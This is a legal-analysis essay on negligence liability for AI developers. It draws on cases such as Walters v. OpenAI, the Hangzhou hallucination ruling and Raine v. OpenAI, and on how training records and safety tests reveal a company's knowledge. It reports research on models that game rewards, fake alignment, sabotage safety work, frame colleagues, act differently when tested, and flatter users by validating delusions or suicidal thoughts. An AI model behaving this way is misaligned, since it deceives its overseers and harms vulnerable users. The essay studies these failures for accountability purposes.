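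Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence could not support a verdict for the other side. It held that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had admitted suffering no harm. It also found no negligence. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes these grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won even if the court had found it negligent.

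Georgia's defamation law compares the defendant with a reasonable publisher with the normal skill and experience of its profession. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court wrote that Walters had offered "no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher" would have used (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to reduce hallucinations, which are false outputs presented as fact, and Walters did not try to rebut this. The court found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care because of those efforts and its "robust and recurrent warnings to users" (quoted in Bar and Bench, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*).

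Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that invents false statements about people, the ABA Journal reported. Judge Tracie Cason answered that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned, a developer would be strictly liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been.

The judge was right to reject the argument as Walters made it. But a developer can be careless in releasing a model even after taking every available precaution, if the remaining danger outweighs the benefits. Walters would have had to prove that it did, and he could hardly have done so with one false statement that hurt nobody.

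Goldman questions the court's reliance on industry standards because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets them and will probably always meet them. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a company can lead its industry and still be careless. Walters could have called an expert to propose a specific precaution, such as training or programming ChatGPT not to summarize a document it had not received. ChatGPT's first reply to the link suggests that this was at least partly achievable.

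The warnings would also be less persuasive in a case like Adams's. They helped OpenAI because Riehl was skeptical and checked the answer. A warning to Soelberg that ChatGPT can make mistakes would have protected his mother only if he had believed it.

### The Hangzhou ruling

A Chinese court explained in more detail what it expected of a chatbot's provider. Song and Wu (2026) report the case in *People's Court Daily* under the title *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI hallucination"). In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him inaccurate information about a campus. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the campus did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information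 was wrong. After he supplied details from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It held that the offer of compensation did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make an offer. It then applied the ordinary fault rule in China's Civil Code instead of strict product liability. The judges considered the chatbot a service and saw no specific purpose for which anyone could write a workable inspection standard. They thought its output was not usually highly dangerous and that strict liability might hold back the industry.

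Another reason the Hangzhou court gave against strict liability was that a provider cannot sufficiently predict or control what the model generates. Weil treats the same fact as a reason for strict liability, but the court was more concerned about the burden on the provider.

Liang complained of lost opportunities and extra costs, not injury to his person or property, so he had to show that the company had breached a duty of care. The court held that a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, conspicuously warn users that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more accurate. When the stakes are high, the court also required a specific warning at the right moment.

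The company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents before it answers. It had also completed the required security filings and assessments, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. It also found that Liang had not proved that he suffered any loss or that the false answer affected his decision about where to apply.

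Some of the duties are much stricter than others. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment published with Song and Wu's report that a provider is at fault whenever its system generates prohibited content. That comes close to strict liability. The provider need only make suitable efforts to ensure accuracy, however, and the court seems to have let industry custom define which efforts are suitable, which a court following *The T.J. Hooper* would not allow.

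But CTILS notes that the court would demand more care from services that offer health care, psychological counseling or emotional companionship. If an American court agreed, the Adams heirs could argue that ChatGPT had become Soelberg's companion. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general-purpose service, and that one user's habits do not change the standard for everybody.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta*

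In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a case about social media, not a chatbot. The plaintiff, K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, had begun using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at age 9. She testified that algorithmic recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications had led to anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

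The jury never considered product liability because Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed those claims in October 2023, though she kept the negligence claims (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Social Media Cases*, 2024). She reasoned that social media platforms are intangible services that people use in very different ways, and that negligence was "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which quotes her ruling, argues that she was wrong because companies design the platforms' features once and distribute them to millions of people.

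K.G.M. had the kind of evidence that Walters lacked. In November 2025 Kuhl refused to end the case before trial. Her ruling, Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al.* (2025), describes one expert's testimony that warnings should be large and prominent, and another's explanation of how YouTube's autoplay contributes to addiction. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known of the dangers. The jury therefore had a specific precaution to consider. On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), the jurors answered yes to the question of whether a "reasonable platform designer or operator" would have warned users.

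Companies designed most of the features at issue. Engineers wrote the software for infinite scroll, which loads posts without end, and for autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. Companies also decide to offer beauty filters and send notifications, even if a trained model helps to alter the face or time the message. Engineers choose a recommendation system's goal too, such as more viewing time, but the system learns from users' behavior which video is likely to keep a particular child watching.

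The verdict does not show how much the recommendations mattered, because the jurors had to decide only whether Meta was negligent in the "design or operation of Instagram", without naming a feature. Kuhl had repeatedly told them not to consider content, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. When she refused a new trial in June 2026, she wrote that there was substantial evidence of harm from Instagram's design features "regardless of any of the content" (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). The verdict therefore supports a claim about designed features much better than one about learned behavior. Both companies have appealed (ABC News, July 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

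Section 230 may be less of an obstacle in chatbot cases. Choi notes substantial doubts about whether it applies to AI output, which the system itself generates. If it does not, the Adams heirs can ask a jury to consider ChatGPT's replies directly. They could also follow K.G.M.'s approach and focus on designed features, such as persistent memory and round-the-clock availability, without explaining how the model became sycophantic. But K.G.M. could say that compulsive use harmed her regardless of what she watched. The heirs allege that Adams's son killed her because of what ChatGPT told him, so they would find it hard to keep the replies out of their case.

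## What training records can show about where a behavior came from

If the Adams heirs cannot keep ChatGPT's replies out of their case, they will have to connect those replies to something OpenAI did while making the model. Most of the evidence will be in OpenAI's training records, meaning its data, reward signals, settings, saved versions of the model and internal discussions. A claimant in an American court can demand relevant records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents, but can get only what the company recorded and kept.

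Good records sometimes let a company trace an unwanted habit to a single decision. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of goblins in its models' answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The company eventually found that a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and later training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. But OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often.

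If the habit had been to encourage delusions, the same investigation would have given a claimant strong evidence of causation. It would also have shown when the company learned the cause. After that, the company would have had to justify continuing with a new model that might have the same flaw.

### Matching records to the parts of a claim

| Record | What it could show | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
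| Dataset versions | Whether the model trained on material like the harmful replies | Factual causation |
| Filtering decisions | What the company removed, what it left in, and why | Breach, foreseeability |
| Reward definitions | Which behavior the company rewarded, and how heavily | Breach, factual causation |
| Grader instructions | What the company told the people or models that scored answers | Breach |
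| Saved versions | When the behavior appeared, and whether a test before release could have found it | Factual causation, constructive knowledge |
| Internal messages | What employees knew, worried about and proposed | Foreseeability, breach |

Grader instructions may be the easiest of these for a jury to understand, because they are written in ordinary language. If a company told its graders to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings, and made no exception for false beliefs, a juror could see the omission without an expert's help. Reward definitions usually need more explanation, though a company may supply it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions in its sycophantic update, and had not properly considered how their conversations with ChatGPT "evolve over time". The Adams heirs could use that statement,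 because their case concerns months of conversation.

Internal messages can help either side. Messages showing that a manager refused an engineer's request for a test damage the developer's case, but a long discussion that weighs a risk and gives sensible reasons for accepting it is good evidence of care.

To show that a careless choice in the files produced the behavior, an expert has to examine the model or train another one.

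### Comparing saved versions

Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, while they train it. An expert can give the same prompts to checkpoints saved before and after a training stage. If the replies dispute a user's delusion before the stage but endorse it afterward, something in that stage probably caused the change.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used this method to find out when fine-tuning goes wrong. They trained models on code with security holes, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, and saved a copy about every five steps in runs of roughly 40 steps. In one run, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved normally until step 8, when it had already learned 93% of the coding task, and then its behavior deteriorated sharply. Someone with only the final copy could not have discovered this. They could not repeat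 the comparison on GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate versions, and a claimant's expert would have the same problem without a court order.

Comparing versions of a model from before and after a stage of training can show that the stage produced a behavior, but not which of the changes made during it was responsible. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, with changes to memory and data. Comparing the versions before and after would show that the update made the model sycophantic. That is enough if the claimant alleges that OpenAI was careless to release the update without testing for sycophancy, but not if the claimant blames the thumbs-up signal specifically.

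There may also be no checkpoints to compare. American companies must preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a developer may have deleted its checkpoints years before anyone was hurt because they take up a lot of storage.

### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspect data or reward signal and see whether the behavior disappears. This closely matches the legal test for factual causation. The expert has to keep everything else the same and, because training involves chance, repeat the run several times. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, three models each misbehaved significantly in one of two runs but not in the other. A single retraining could therefore lead a court to wrongly blame or wrongly clear the suspect data or reward signal.

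A model can also learn a behavior after its most obvious source has been removed from the training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts that the text supported, such as which city is the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned, and many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. The original model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the second model missed only 261 of those.

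A developer could use this result to argue that its model would have flattered delusional users even if one dataset had been left out, since flattery is common online. The argument would be weaker against a claimant who challenges a whole stage of training or the lack of a test for this behavior.

Cost also limits the method. An expert can easily afford to repeat a fine-tuning run on a few thousand examples, but repeating the pre-training of a leading model for one lawsuit is not realistic.

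### Estimating each example's influence

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Statisticians invented them, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. They are one kind of data attribution, which means measuring how much each training example contributed to a behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues write the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

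Here z is a training example and z′ is the output under investigation, such as a reply that endorses a delusion. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇L, lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients of the whole training set change as the weights move. Multiplying the training example's gradient by the inverse of H, written H⁻¹, estimates how the weights would differ if that example had counted a little less. The formula combines this estimate with the gradient for the harmful output. A high score means learning from the example made the output more likely, and a negative score means it made the output less likely.

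Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model, because the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would improve the result, but developers usually stop earlier.

Even the approximations are slow. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, needed about 19 minutes to score 1,000 training examples on models with 7 and 8 billion weights, not counting preparation of the Hessian. At that speed, a million examples would take nearly two weeks on the same equipment. Software is improving quickly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several attribution methods on models with as many as 110 billion weights, using four high-end chips. But each test run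 covered only 512 short passages, and developers pre-train on trillions of words. *Influcoder* (2026) still describes the computation needed for modern training sets as prohibitive.

The accuracy of methods for tracing a behavior to training examples is a bigger problem for a court. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, then retrained it 400 times on different selections of data to measure what the examples contributed. They compared the results with the predictions of four methods, using a correlation on which 1 would be perfect. MAGIC, which works backward through the entire training run, scored 0.98. SOURCE, which uses a few checkpoints, scored 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar, two influence-function methods that need only the finished model, scored 0.26 and 0.18. A developer that deletes its checkpoints therefore deletes what an expert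 would need to use the more accurate methods.

No one can retrain a leading model 400 times to check such scores, so researchers use easier tests on larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ruis and colleagues of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the 500 most influential documents included one containing the answer only 30% to 55% of the time. In Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiments on the small Wikipedia model, only 19% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both halves of it. Many of the rest were loosely relevant, but they warn that mistaken attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

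The method is more convincing when an expert uses it to identify suspect training examples and then retrains the model to confirm their effect. Kowal and colleagues did this with datasets that mixed ordinary examples with harmful ones, such as bad medical advice. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the models became substantially less malicious. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% sometimes made the models more malicious than training on everything. Standard influence functions could still give misleading results because of a reply's wording. When a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws, the scores pointed to training material about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues got more sensible results by tracing a malicious trait inside the model instead of the exact words of one reply.

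A federal judge deciding whether to admit this kind of expert testimony can consider the method's known error rate. An influence score computed from a finished model without retraining would be easy to attack on that ground.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Even perfect tracing proves only where a behavior came from. To prove carelessness, the claimant must also show that a reasonable company would have expected trouble from that source, which can depend on what researchers had published at the time. Three experiments from 2025 are likely to matter in many cases.

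In February of that year, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user about the security holes. The model then gave alarming answers, including some about killing people or taking over the world, to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

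*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did models trained on insecure code with an educational purpose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), however, reports that the educational purpose removed most of the effect in the original study, but that some of the effect remained in a later study of open models.

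The vulnerable code was the same in both versions, so an expert who looked only at the code would not see why one dataset was so much more dangerous. In discovery, the claimant therefore needs the users' requests as well as the assistant's answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code increased deceptive answers by 23 percentage points. They also asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. It wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. However, only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned in both runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights.

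Before February 2025, a careful fine-tuner could have known that further training sometimes weakens a model's safeguards, because researchers had published that finding in 2024. The finding was a good reason to repeat the original safety tests after fine-tuning, though it hardly suggested that a coding assistant would threaten violence. But a claimant can describe the danger in fairly general terms at the breach stage, so a company that ran no tests might still have been careless.

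A company that fine-tuned a very large model on flawed examples after these findings were published would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Someone who fine-tuned a small model could reply that the effect seldom appears in models of that size. Schreiber and Goldstein also identified an easy precaution in May 2026, which was to stop training early. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, this would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about its task.

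### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model on another's output, which is called distillation. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model can pick up a trait from its "teacher" through data with no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that was not a properly formatted list. They then took a student with the same base model as the teacher and trained it on 10,000 of the lists. For comparison, they trained another student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction.

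The students often came to name the teacher's favorite animal as their own. The effect was larger with politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the comparison student. But a simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favored pandas from ordinary ones scored only 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up misalignment from a teacher model's data, even when the data seems unrelated to it, and that program code and written reasoning can carry a trait as well as numbers can. A claimant would then learn nothing about the source of the behavior from reading the dataset. A more useful record would identify the model that generated the data and the instructions it had at the time, including its system prompt.

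Before July 2025, a company that carefully screened synthetic training data for harmful content had done about as much as anyone could expect. Afterward, a careful company would also record where that data came from and test the student model for the teacher model's bad traits. It might also choose a teacher with a different base model, since the original experiments mostly failed to pass traits between different models. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which a trait passed between architectures through ordinary text, so using a different base model is not a complete safeguard.

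The effect is erratic, so it is uncertain how much more the law should expect. Ministral, one of the three models van der Weijden and colleagues tested, was almost unaffected, and some students based on another model became less likely to name the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Detection may also get easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify the hidden trait from the changes to the student's weights, without the training data. If that becomes routine, a company that does not look for hidden traits will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about them.

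### Reward hacking that spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model may earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a working program can write one that exits before the tests run, so no test fails. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models began to misbehave elsewhere after learning such tricks in the company's own coding exercises. The models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to accept their training goals.

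A claimant may find this kind of learned behavior easier to explain than most, because a person wrote the scoring program and an expert can point to the flaw that let the model cheat, as they could with a misplaced decimal point in a hospital pump's software. The company's records may also show how often the model cheated at each training step.

Other researchers have tried to reproduce Anthropic's result, with mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute trained four open models and, as a control, ran the same training with the loopholes closed. Most models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but serious misbehavior was inconsistent. One model framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials of a simulated office scenario, while others barely changed.

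*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. The researchers gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating was the practical way to pass. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Closing the loopholes prevented the problem. So did an instruction, also from the Anthropic study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. But Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from that instruction.

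Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea, that reward hacking is acceptable, through about 56,000 artificial documents. The model approved of reward hacking when questioned, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A developer that took this precaution and checked it only by questioning the model would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

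Developers knew about reward hacking long before November 2025. A company that left obvious loopholes in its scoring programs before then could therefore have been careless if the cheating itself caused the injury, for example by producing unsafe code that passed its tests. It is less clear that the company should have expected cheating at code to lead to other misconduct. But earlier in 2025, Taylor and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning a model on harmless examples of reward hacking could cause emergent misalignment, so someone who followed the research would have had some warning before Anthropic published.

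Publication dates also matter less when a company discovers a danger itself. Anthropic knew its results before the public did. If any developer ran similar experiments and kept quiet about the results, a claimant could use its internal messages to prove that it knew of the danger.

### What the law makes companies write down

Legislators have begun to require some of these records. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (California Legislature, 2024) requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The requirement took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data and when they first used each dataset, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The statute also covers companies that "substantially modify" a system, according to Alston & Bird's *California Passes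 Generative AI Training Transparency Bill*. That should include many companies that fine-tune existing models.

A claimant would learn little from such a summary. Parker writes in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that the statute does not define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer can disclose that it used synthetic data without identifying the teacher model or its instructions, which would be the crucial facts in a case of subliminal learning. The statute covers only data, so it also leaves out reward definitions, grader instructions and checkpoints. Goodwin expects developers to have trouble documenting models that have changed over time or use data of unclear origin, which suggests that some never kept the records a claimant would want.

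The EU AI Act requires more. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider gives this documentation to regulators on request, but not to injured people. Businesses that build the model into their products receive separate information under Annex XII, including the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. The public gets only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A hospital that builds a developer's model into its system might therefore know considerably more about the model's origins than an injured patient does.

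Both laws require developers to describe training, but an expert cannot rerun an experiment from a description. A developer could comply with both laws and still have deleted every checkpoint saved before the stage that went wrong.

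## What safety tests and release decisions can show about what a company knew

A developer that has deleted its checkpoints may still have the results of tests it ran on the model's behavior before or after release. These results can be more useful than training records for proving breach, because breach depends on what the developer knew or should have known. If a tester reported a month before release that the model agreed with delusional users, the claimant can prove that the company knew of the danger without explaining how the model learned this behavior.

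### Failed, missing and passed tests

A failed test is the most direct evidence of knowledge. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn while doing their jobs, so a developer whose testers watched the model endorse a delusion could hardly call that behavior unforeseeable. The developer could still deny that it was careless. Every model fails some tests, and the developer may have retrained this one, tested it again and released it with a small remaining risk that the benefits justified. The claimant therefore needs the records from between the failed test and the release, which should show who saw the result and what they did about it.

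If the developer never ran the test, the claimant has to rely on constructive knowledge. An expert must testify that a reasonable developer would have run such a test at the time, and the claimant must also show that the test would have revealed the danger. If the developer kept the version it released, the expert can run the missing test on it now. If the model endorses delusions in half of the trials, almost any test would have caught the problem, but if it does so once in 10,000 trials, a test of reasonable size would probably have missed it. Skipping the test for fear of creating evidence does little to help the developer at this stage if a reasonable developer would have run it.

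A passed test supports the defense because it shows that the developer took some care and had reason to think the model was safe. How much it helps depends on what would have happened if the model had failed. In its account of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI distinguished tests that could block a release from tests used mainly to track progress. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, although the company also checked answers about suicide and health. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress. A test that cannot stop a release is poor evidence of care, because a bad result might have changed nothing, but it is still good evidence of what the company knew, since somebody there read the result.

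### How much 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations in which a user describes a delusion, and the model never endorses it. Let p be the chance that the model fails in any one conversation of this kind. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

A model that fails once in every 1,000 conversations would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20. If a model passes all 3,000, a company can say with 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. For any large number of tests, n, without a failure, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n.

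In a million similar conversations, a model at that limit would fail about 1,000 times. A popular chatbot can reach a million such conversations quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account of the April update, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 500 of them described a delusion to it, there would be a million such conversations a week.

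The developer can fairly point out that a perfect model would also produce 3,000 clean tests, so the upper limit of 1,000 failures in a million conversations is not an estimate of the real failure rate. A claimant does not need to know the real rate to argue that the developer was careless. The claimant can argue that the company knew how many people would use the model, knew that its test could not rule out that many failures, and could have afforded a bigger test.

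But reducing the upper limit to 1 in a million would take about 3 million conversations without a failure. A developer can automate the work by having a second model play the user and a third score the replies, but people still have to check the scoring, and long conversations cost more to run than short ones. A jury might well decide that no reasonable developer would run that many tests, and that watching for failures after release was the more sensible precaution.

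A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the upper limit on the failure rate only from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000. It would matter far more in the lawsuit, because the developer would then have seen the model do what later hurt someone.

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. A set of 3,000 prompts made by rewording ten scripts contains much less information than 3,000 different conversations. If each test is one question and one answer, a perfect score reveals little about how the model behaves after weeks of conversation with the same person.

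Passing a test also doesn't predict how a model will treat customers if the model can tell the test from ordinary use and behaves better during it, though a failure is still informative. Now that developers know models can do this, a developer that relies on a clean result may have to show that it looked for the problem, perhaps by comparing the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real conversations.

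### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update had done well in most of the company's tests before release. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, staff tested many small adjustments separately, combined them and then evaluated the result. The adjustments in the sycophantic update included the reward signal based on users' ratings and the changes to memory.

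OpenAI later wrote that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. It also wrote that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not say when it learned either of these things. A claimant would want to know whether an engineer had raised these concerns before the release, since a written warning would make the new reward signal look like a known risk instead of an honest mistake.

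In the review before release, automated tests, including tests of the model's behavior, generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery should be expected to do well on such a test. OpenAI concluded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

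Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Some were uneasy about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Managers decided that these subjective impressions did not outweigh the good test results.

A claimant could argue that OpenAI set up these checks to catch what automated tests miss, then disregarded them when they worked. OpenAI could answer that a vague feeling about tone is not a warning of danger. On the testers' comments alone, OpenAI seems to have the better argument, unless the testers' original notes turn out to be more specific than OpenAI's summary of them.

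The lack of a sycophancy test is a bigger problem for OpenAI. The company acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It had research projects on related subjects, such as emotional reliance, but had not turned them into tests that a model must pass before release. A claimant could therefore argue that OpenAI knew of the risk, had people who could measure it, and released the update without measuring it.

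OpenAI's best reply is that its staff might reasonably have expected flattery to irritate users but not endanger them. The company wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But it was already testing the model's answers about suicide, so it knew that some people brought serious personal problems to ChatGPT.

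OpenAI's response after release looks more careful. Staff intervened after two days of monitoring, and the full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Someone harmed during those days could still challenge the release, but would have trouble arguing that the company reacted too slowly.

The episode may matter most to people harmed later. Soelberg killed his mother in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI publicly described the problem. The Adams heirs do not have to show that he used the withdrawn version. They can use OpenAI's account to prove that the company knew about this kind of behavior, then ask for the results of the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised to add. If later versions passed a demanding test, the account would help the heirs much less.

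Courts generally let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI might persuade a judge to exclude its promise to let behavior problems block future releases, because the promise is a later safety improvement. Its statement that it had no sycophancy test would be harder to exclude, because that statement describes the company's conduct before the release. Calling the release "the wrong call" is not an admission of negligence, since a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Florida's attorney general has quoted OpenAI's first account in a complaint against the company, according to PPC Land.

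### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC for his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and drew him away from his family. It quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the sycophantic update, which it released about two weeks after Adam died. OpenAI's remark that its staff had discussed sycophancy for a while is more useful to the parents, provided that discovery shows the discussions began before his death.

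The parents' case about testing begins almost a year earlier. They allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the release of GPT-4o up to May 13, 2024, after learning that Google would present a new model on May 14. Their lawyers cite press reports that the company then compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. The parents also allege that safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and that Altman personally overruled them. The parents' lawyers quote an employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. They also cite a later admission by the team that tested for catastrophic risks that the process had been "squeezed".

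If internal messages confirm this, a jury could easily conclude that the release date determined how much testing the company did. But the parents must also connect the lost testing with Adam's death. A team that studies catastrophic risks looks for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so more weeks of that work might not have revealed anything about how the model would talk to a suicidal teenager. The parents need the original test plan to find out whether the company dropped or shortened any test involving long conversations about self-harm.

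Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after the release, and died seven months later. OpenAI kept updating the model throughout this period and had many chances to run tests it had missed. The parents may therefore do better to focus on what the company tested between May 2024 and April 2025 than on one hurried week.

In August 2025, OpenAI published test results for GPT-4o and a newer model, GPT-5. The parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, infer from them that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o's handling of self-harm with isolated questions, on which it scored 100% in the category covering instructions for self-harm. They say it scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several exchanges. If they are right, the original test gave a perfect score because it left out the conditions in which the model was most likely to fail.

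OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that GPT-4o had passed thorough tests. Both sides could be telling the truth, because a model can pass a test made of single questions and still be unsafe in long conversations. The dispute would then depend on whether a reasonable developer would have tested long conversations by the time Adam was using the model. The parents can argue that OpenAI had given the model a memory and expected people to talk to it at length, while OpenAI can argue that methods for testing long conversations were less developed in 2024.

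The 73.5% figure also has weaknesses. OpenAI published it four months after Adam died, and the version it tested may not have been the one he used. An expert could settle this by running the same test on the versions available to Adam, if OpenAI kept them. Developers also tend to fill such tests with difficult prompts, so a failure rate of 26.5% does not mean that a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong.

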